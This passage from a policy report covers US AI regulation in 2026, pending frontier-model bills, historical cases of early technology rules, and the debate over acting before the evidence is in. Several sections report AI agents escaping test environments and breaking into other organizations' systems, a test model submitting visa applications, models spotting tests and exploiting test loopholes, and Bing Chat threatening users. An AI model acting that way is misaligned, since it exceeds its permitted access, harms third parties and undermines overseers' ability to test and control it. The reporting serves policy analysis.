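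The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights. The department had earlier held that potential access alone is not a release, and that cloud computing is a service outside the rules.

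Officials could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version they buy, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exempt that version. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but its restrictions covered foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the restrictions ended.

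The government did not publish its reason for the letter. Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but it called these bypasses minor and said other companies' models had them too. A report about safeguards therefore seems to have prompted the letter, though the models' hacking ability was probably part of the reason, since a bypass matters only if the model can do harm. The Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

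### Does a company need approval to release a model?

In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick also phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. OpenAI agreed to the limit but wrote that this should not become "the long-term default", as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports.

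The limits ended by 8 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying OpenAI did not need any, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Nine days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organizations would get early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves.

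Some observers therefore think the United States already has a licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Neither the June order nor the testing framework that agencies drew up under it requires companies to get approval. Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design the framework. Companies reviewed a draft at the White House on 4 August, and the administration finalized it that month but did not publish the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for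 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Companies can choose whether to join. Those that do may agree to take on duties, but outsiders cannot check which ones.

The officials' requests carry weight because of the June letter. Section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later. A company that ignores a request now risks having the department cut off its foreign customers overnight, even if the courts might eventually overturn that decision. The FAA's 2007 drone notice was also guidance that got its force from older law, but aviation law prohibited most of the flights in question. No federal law prohibits a company from releasing a model without permission, so the term "de facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies but not their legal duties.

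Five Democratic senators complained on 4 August that such case-by-case decisions would push customers toward Chinese models. Their letter asked the administration to identify the legal authority behind the restrictions and the standards officials apply.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into another organization's network, although nobody had told them to. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August. By 10 September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links these disclosures to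 the promises companies made at the end of September.

These incidents exposed a gap in the June framework, which was meant to give the government a look at a model before trusted partners or the public could use it. The OpenAI models caused the damage while they were still inside the company, so a review before release would have come too late.

The incidents also came closer to a warning shot than anything before them. The European Commission could open investigations under the AI Act, but American officials had no comparable law and asked the companies for promises.

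### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what their models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
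- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though its measures could later become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed. On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required government review of frontier models.

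Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on the risks and benefits of AI and the government's responsibilities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president, the defense secretary and Sacks (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that ends in mid-February 2027. One of its vice chairs will build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Trump’s AI task force starts work*). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

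The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to some with the task force. They promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). An auditor who starts in December may have no agreed standard to check against until the end of January, and the company being audited will have written that standard.

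The accord, its deadlines and the testing framework are at step two on the scale of engagement, and the task force is at step one. State laws are the only lasting American rules that specifically bind frontier developers.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models. It would also have made CAISI a permanent body responsible for a new federal safety regime. One safety group thought the draft did too little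 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. An outside auditor would certify that each of these companies follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, a private verifier licensed by the government would also assess whether the framework is good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. This second check matters more, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

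Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order a model suspended or restricted in an emergency. The order could cover a company's internal use of its model, which would close the gap that the OpenAI incident exposed. In exchange, states could not pass new laws on transparency, audits or incident reports for frontier developers (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*).

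The OpenAI incident happened to become public the week the bill was introduced. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited it as a reason to act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, later sought to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). An accident that becomes public when a bill is already waiting is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy window, but Congress did not use it. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, still lists H.R. 9925 as pending in committee.

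### The three bills of December

In the first week of December, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

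| Bill | Who tests the models | Who can stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers and auditors | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | No new ones on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department, if a model is dangerous | Stronger ones stay |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department, whose approval developers need before release | Stronger ones stay |
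| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones stay |

The MONITOR Act would require prior approval for frontier models, as the law already does by default for new medical devices. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its strength would depend on the verifiers. A company that can choose its verifier has some reason to choose a lenient one, and the government's control over licenses would be the main safeguard.

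Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strictest of the three. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use and before release. If the standards came with settled tests, they would be the first American performance standards for frontier models. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

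Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models, but most of the act's duties would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would not apply until the middle of 2028. For comparison, only 14 months passed between Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and the OpenAI escape. The emergency power is meant to cover the gap, but officials would have to judge a model's danger before the standards and evaluators exist.

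None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto what it passes.

### What moved officials

| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Step | Whom it bound | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order 14409 | 2 | Federal agencies | Mythos in April, a stronger draft dropped in May |
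| 12 June | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 4, for one company | Anthropic, until 30 June | Reported ways around the models' safeguards |
| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | 2 | Nobody | The June order and letter |
| August | Testing framework | 2 | Nobody | Deadline in the June order |
| 29 September | White House accord | 2 | Nobody | Hacking incidents at three companies |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | 1 | Nobody | The accord |
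| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | 2 | Nobody | First weeks of the task force, midterm elections |

Officials responded quickly to what the models could do. The executive order came eight weeks after Mythos, and Trahan's support for a federal bill and the request to OpenAI both trace back to the models' hacking skills. But officials feared what enemies might do with the models, and nobody in the administration said they were acting because the models now matched human experts. Not every new demonstration led to stricter rules. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in cryptography in early December, the NSA urged faster upgrades to encryption, which puts no duty on AI developers.

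The incidents probably had more influence on what the government asked for. The accord's promise to stop models from hacking other systems and the reporting system that the task force is building both address the specific failure of the summer. This match is better evidence of the incidents' influence than timing alone. Even so, Congress did not pass a law, despite a run of incidents at three leading companies and bills that were already written.

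The influence of elections is harder to judge. The accord came five weeks before the midterms of 3 November, which fits an attempt to reassure voters and a reaction to the incidents equally well. The December bills are clearer evidence of electoral influence. Overriding state laws had been central to Obernolte's effort since before June, but all three bills leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, Trahan had less need to offer Republicans an override of state laws.

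The companies got much of the light regulation they asked for but little of the firm regulation. On 3 June OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has not done so. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill to monitor self-improving AI systems as a direct response to that request, but the bill would mainly gather information. By contrast, the accord needed only the companies' signatures.

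Existing law explains the pattern better than any of these. The EU already had a law in force when the incidents happened and opened investigations. The Commerce Department had an export statute it could stretch, and used it against Anthropic within days of an order that avoided mandatory rules. Where American officials had no such law, they asked for cooperation, however strong the evidence about the models was.

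## Rules made before a technology worked

In 2026 American officials had strong evidence that frontier models were dangerous but few laws they could use. In some other fields, governments wrote rules while the technology was still a prototype or a laboratory result. Human performance played almost no part in those decisions, since most of the technologies did things that people cannot do. These cases are useful for working out what made early action possible. They cannot show how often governments act early, because people remember them for the early action.

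### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s engineers could build a laser that permanently blinded people at a distance. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, such weapons could be as small as a rifle, worked over several kilometers and were close to large-scale production. The US Army was developing one, and a Chinese state company was offering another for export. The weapon already worked, so the ban was early only in that no army had used it widely. In 1995 Inter Press Service described reports of its use in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia as unsubstantiated.

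Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross spent the next few years studying it with doctors, lawyers and weapons experts. Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, wanted a ban "before the disaster begins". The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, credits senior officials in the Clinton administration with reversing a 22-year-old position. On 13 October, the United States and 43 other countries approved the ban as a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

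The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and it defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with no prospect of recovery. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide weapons and attack optical equipment, even if some people lose their sight as a result. The ban doesn't protect a soldier who is looking through binoculars. Arkin warned that loopholes remained, but the exemptions probably made agreement easier because they let armies keep the lasers they valued.

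The same conference was also meant to agree on stricter rules for landmines but did not finish, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control. Many armies already relied on mines. Governments agreed on tighter limits the following May, and most signed a full ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The contrast supports Collingridge's point that a technology is easier to control before it spreads.

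*New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law review article, calls the protocol on blinding lasers "a landmark decision", the first in more than a century to ban a specific weapon before it was widely deployed. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and an undated United Nations treaty record, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, lists 109 parties. Nobody has confirmed the use of a purpose-built blinding laser in war since then. The treaty may be only part of the reason, because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person.

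### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. They got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and nobody knew whether the method could produce a human baby. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a protocol against creating a person genetically identical to another.

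Britain already had a fertility regulator, which licensed work on embryos under a 1990 Act. Ministers assumed that the Act covered cloning and that the regulator would refuse any request to do it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover cloning, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilization, which cloning skips. At the time, an Italian doctor, Severino Antinori, was publicly planning to clone babies. Nineteen days after the ruling, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilization.

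Higher courts later overturned the ruling, so the older law would have been enough. Parliament passed the ban when it did because of an apparent gap in existing law, and the state of cloning science had little to do with the timing. In 2008 Parliament made the ban part of a broader law.

The British Act still let scientists clone embryos for research under license. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in July 2001 to ban cloning both for research and to produce babies, but the Senate did not pass the bill because many senators wanted to protect the research. Congress has never passed a ban, though few members defended cloning babies.

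There is still no confirmed human clone. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys, with two surviving births from 21 surrogate mothers. Anyone who tried to clone a person would therefore risk many failed pregnancies, and that danger probably deters doctors as much as the law does.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, fearing that altered bacteria could spread disease. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

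The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, called for weakened bacteria in riskier work, and prohibited some experiments, such as releasing altered organisms into the environment. NIH could withdraw grants, so universities in effect had to follow the guidelines. Martin Cline of UCLA lost some of his grants after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval in 1980. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, except where a local law applied, as in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 1977.

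Tests then suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared. For example, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. It could do this on its own because Congress had considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. American regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in 1982, so the early restrictions did not hold the industry back for long.

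### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only case in this section in which a machine takes over a human decision. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before deployment.

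The directive does not ban any weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that it addresses the risk of unintended attacks caused by jamming, decoys or malfunctions, and noted that a Pentagon advisory board had just urged the military to use autonomy more aggressively. The timing suggests that officials wanted a procedure for building autonomous weapons as much as a limit on them. The directive binds only the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

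According to Breaking Defense, the January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch objected that officials could still waive some reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the directive has ever stopped a weapon.

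On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require ways for operators to intervene and a record of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the military to make the most of the same technology.

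### New codes before quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. No such machine existed in December 2016, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements, or in August 2024, when it published the first three finished standards.

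An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, which is why NIST could not wait. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the reasoning as an inequality:

x + y > z

To keep data secret, an organization has to start switching to new codes well before a capable quantum computer exists. The lead time it needs is the time the switch will take plus the time the data must stay secret. If a hospital needs 10 years to switch and must protect records for 20 years, it has to start 30 years ahead. If the computer is 25 years away, the hospital is already five years late.

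NIST had run a similar open competition for an earlier encryption standard. Researchers spent years trying to break the 82 entries in the post-quantum competition, and in 2022 one researcher broke a leading candidate, Rainbow, over a weekend on a laptop. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model had helped weaken HAWK, a candidate for a later standard, without affecting any system in use.

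The standards then proved useful against a danger NIST had not planned for. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new NIST standards use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

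The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from the small newsletter The Rupture Brief, the National Security Agency called the findings "a significant threat" in its own notice on 2 December, but a joint statement with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat.

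Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world was already changing its codes. But a finished standard protects only those who have adopted it. Two of the three standards also rely, as HAWK did, on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. AI could still find a weakness in those problems, though the third standard uses a different method.

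### Britain's red flags

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is the usual example of a foolish early rule. In the popular story, timid politicians made motorists drive slowly behind a man with a red flag, and Britain lost the car industry to France and Germany.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in towns, and it required one of the crew to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament was regulating steam traction engines, which weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. It dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, before Carl Benz patented his car in 1886.

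The rest of the law did the harm, because it still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle and kept the speed limits. The Act covered almost any road vehicle not pulled by an animal, so it applied to light petrol cars when they reached Britain in the 1890s. In January 1896 a Kent court fined Walter Arnold for driving one at about 8 miles an hour. That November Parliament exempted light vehicles and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

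The law therefore obstructed cars on British roads for only a few years, though it may have discouraged inventors for longer. It worked badly because lawmakers defined the vehicles as horseless, although the danger came mostly from their weight and noise. Parliament took ten years after Benz's patent to correct the definition.

### Why early rules are harder for AI

| Rule | State of the technology | What the rule restricts | Commercial stake | Body already in place |
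|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser protocol, 1995 | Working weapons, little or no use | Lasers designed to blind | Small | Weapons convention |
| British cloning Act, 2001 | Cloned animals, no humans | One medical act | Almost none | Fertility regulator |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | New laboratory method | Listed experiments | Small at first | Funding agency |
| Pentagon directive, 2012 | Mostly defensive systems | Weapons without senior approval | Large | Military command |
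| Post-quantum standards, 2024 | Quantum computers too small | Nothing by itself | Some, mostly in favor | Standards agency |

The laser protocol and the cloning Act have held up best. Each forbids an act that a court or an inspector could recognize and that hardly anyone was making money from. Each also left related activities that people valued, such as rangefinding and embryo research, legal. The failed American cloning bill had an equally clear target, but it also threatened research.

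An existing institution helped in every case, but having one isn't enough. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same convention that produced the laser ban, but as of March 2026 international forums still had no agreed definition of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Armies also want these weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

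Frontier models lack most of these advantages. It is hard to define what to forbid because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in encryption can help a spy read messages or help a bank replace its codes in time. Developers have far more money at stake than the makers of blinding lasers did, and lobbying by the technology industry helped weaken California's law. The EU could give the job to the Commission, but the American body that tests models has no power to stop a release.

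Some narrower uses of AI fit the pattern. The EU banned social scoring by governments, a specific practice that few European companies sold. The Senate committee's defense bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties had backed since 2023. No company sells such a system, and the military already controls every launch. The committee left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association.

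## Whether to write rules before the evidence is in

The harm a blinding laser does to an eye was easy to demonstrate, so governments could agree to ban the weapon before armies used it widely. The worst dangers of frontier models are harder to demonstrate in advance. People who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before writing them.

### The evidence dilemma

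*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but researchers need time to learn how the models affect society. A government that acts too early may adopt measures that fail or do harm and then find them hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the added concern that some of the damage may be done before the data arrive.

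More than 100 experts contributed to the document, including nominees from over 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations, but two of its findings weaken the case for waiting. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Both changes make testing before release less reliable, so waiting longer doesn't guarantee better evidence.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In a February 2026 assessment of work published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not permanently escape human control. By September 2026, three companies had disclosed incidents in which agents broke out of their tests. These fell far short of what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control, but lawmakers who relied on the assessment would not have expected the incidents.

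### The case for tying policy to evidence

Governor Newsom made one version of the case for waiting for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell disagree with this position but collect several other versions of it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that highly committal rules should require strong evidence of the risks they address.

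The argument rests on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot prevents little. The trial in which GPT-4 gave people planning a biological attack no statistically significant help is the kind of evidence this approach needs. Comparing risks this way can also reveal a better place for a rule. For example, a government worried about biological weapons can regulate the companies that sell the materials, which would also stop attackers who never use AI.

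Many supporters of waiting for evidence want officials to encourage testing before release in the meantime, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, because someone who tests a model's safeguards can break the company's terms of use and lose access.

The weakness of waiting for evidence is that nobody has said how much is enough. Health policy relies heavily on randomized trials and economic policy accepts forecasts, but AI policy has no settled standard. Without one, an opponent of any rule can always say that the evidence falls short.

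### How a demand for evidence can block it

Casper and colleagues think that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner.

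Their argument depends on who holds the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices that led to it. Companies also have a legal reason not to keep such records, because a plaintiff can use an engineer's written warning in court. The most useful documents may never exist unless a law requires them.

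A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

Casper and colleagues list 15 duties that would produce evidence without assuming any particular danger, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine and partly met five, while the United States fully met one, because it had a government body that tests models. California and New York have since required developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks.

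They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign for further research, though supporters of evidence-based policy warn against that industry's tactics too. They point out that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not list. Those ties are a good reason to check the group's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

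The case for process rules is strongest when they cost little to follow. Registering a model takes some paperwork, while an independent risk assessment can cost a developer far more. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised most of these measures, but smaller firms have not. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. The reply is that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This reply is mostly right, though an agency that collects reports may also come to want more power.

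The two camps mostly agree about reporting duties but disagree about binding restrictions and performance standards. Without a legal duty to report, evidence depends on voluntary cooperation. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that Washington asked American companies in 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, and later dropped the request.

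### Permission by default, and resilience

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularized the opposite default in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. In his view, society can deal with other problems as they appear. Regulators see the victims of products they allowed, but not the people whom blocked products would have helped. Laws against fraud and negligence also apply to new technologies from the start.

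Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes projects that went ahead without anyone having to ask permission. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla makes open software and has a stake in the debate, but a licensing system designed for the largest companies could easily have stopped such projects if it had covered them.

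Sam Altman has defended a similar trade, telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, according to Linford (2026) in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*. His company sells that access, so it would gain from the trade whether or not the public did.

Dealing with problems as they appear works when the harm is limited and visible, and a court can make someone pay for it. It works badly when the harm is irreversible, as it can be after a developer releases a model's weights.

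Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations change slowly and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defenses and call resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, which can be improved by, for example, strengthening power grids and hospital networks.

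Resilience avoids much of the evidence dilemma, because many resilience measures are useful even if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is also safer from ordinary criminals. But timing is still a problem. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that the operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Failures can also spread between systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which then causes more power cuts.

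### Why parity is a poor trigger for rules about danger

A government that waits for evidence still has to decide what evidence it is waiting for. Matching human performance is an obvious candidate, and it makes sense for self-driving cars, where the main danger is that the car drives worse than the person it replaces. It makes much less sense for a technology that people can misuse.

A system that performs worse than a person can still do great harm if it is cheap enough. Suppose a swindler fools 2% of the people he calls, at $2 a call, and a program fools only 0.2%, at one cent a call. The swindler's calls cost $100 per victim and the program's cost $5. The program can also make a million calls in a day. If a regulator waited for the program to match the swindler's success rate, most of the damage would be done before the regulator acted.

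A technology can cause harm without matching human performance. Eguiluz and colleagues describe a fake recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 election campaign and only had to sound convincing for a few days. They also cite SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. A court ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights, partly because it was opaque. SyRI caused harm by applying hidden scores to many people, and the harm would have been much the same whether or not the scores were as good as a caseworker's judgment.

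AI also improves unevenly across tasks. Bengio and colleagues call its performance "jagged" because systems that answer expert science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture. In 2026, models became good enough at hacking to alarm US officials. That year, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents conduct open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Someone waiting for AI to match people in general would have seen no need to act yet, even though its hacking ability was already a concern.

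Individual abilities can also improve very quickly. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted would resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models solved about 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%.

Parity can also give false alarms. The racing drone that beat human champions in 2023 met the definition, but it put nobody in danger.

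People may keep disagreeing about whether a system has passed even a well-chosen test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

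Yudkowsky concluded that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent alarm for human-level AI, because experts would keep calling it distant until it was very close. Casper and colleagues make a similar point by quoting the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway: "Any evidence can be denied by parties sufficiently determined".

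Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how much attention AI would get. ChatGPT led governments in several countries to act within months. But disagreement about the danger continued, even after the hacking incidents of 2026.

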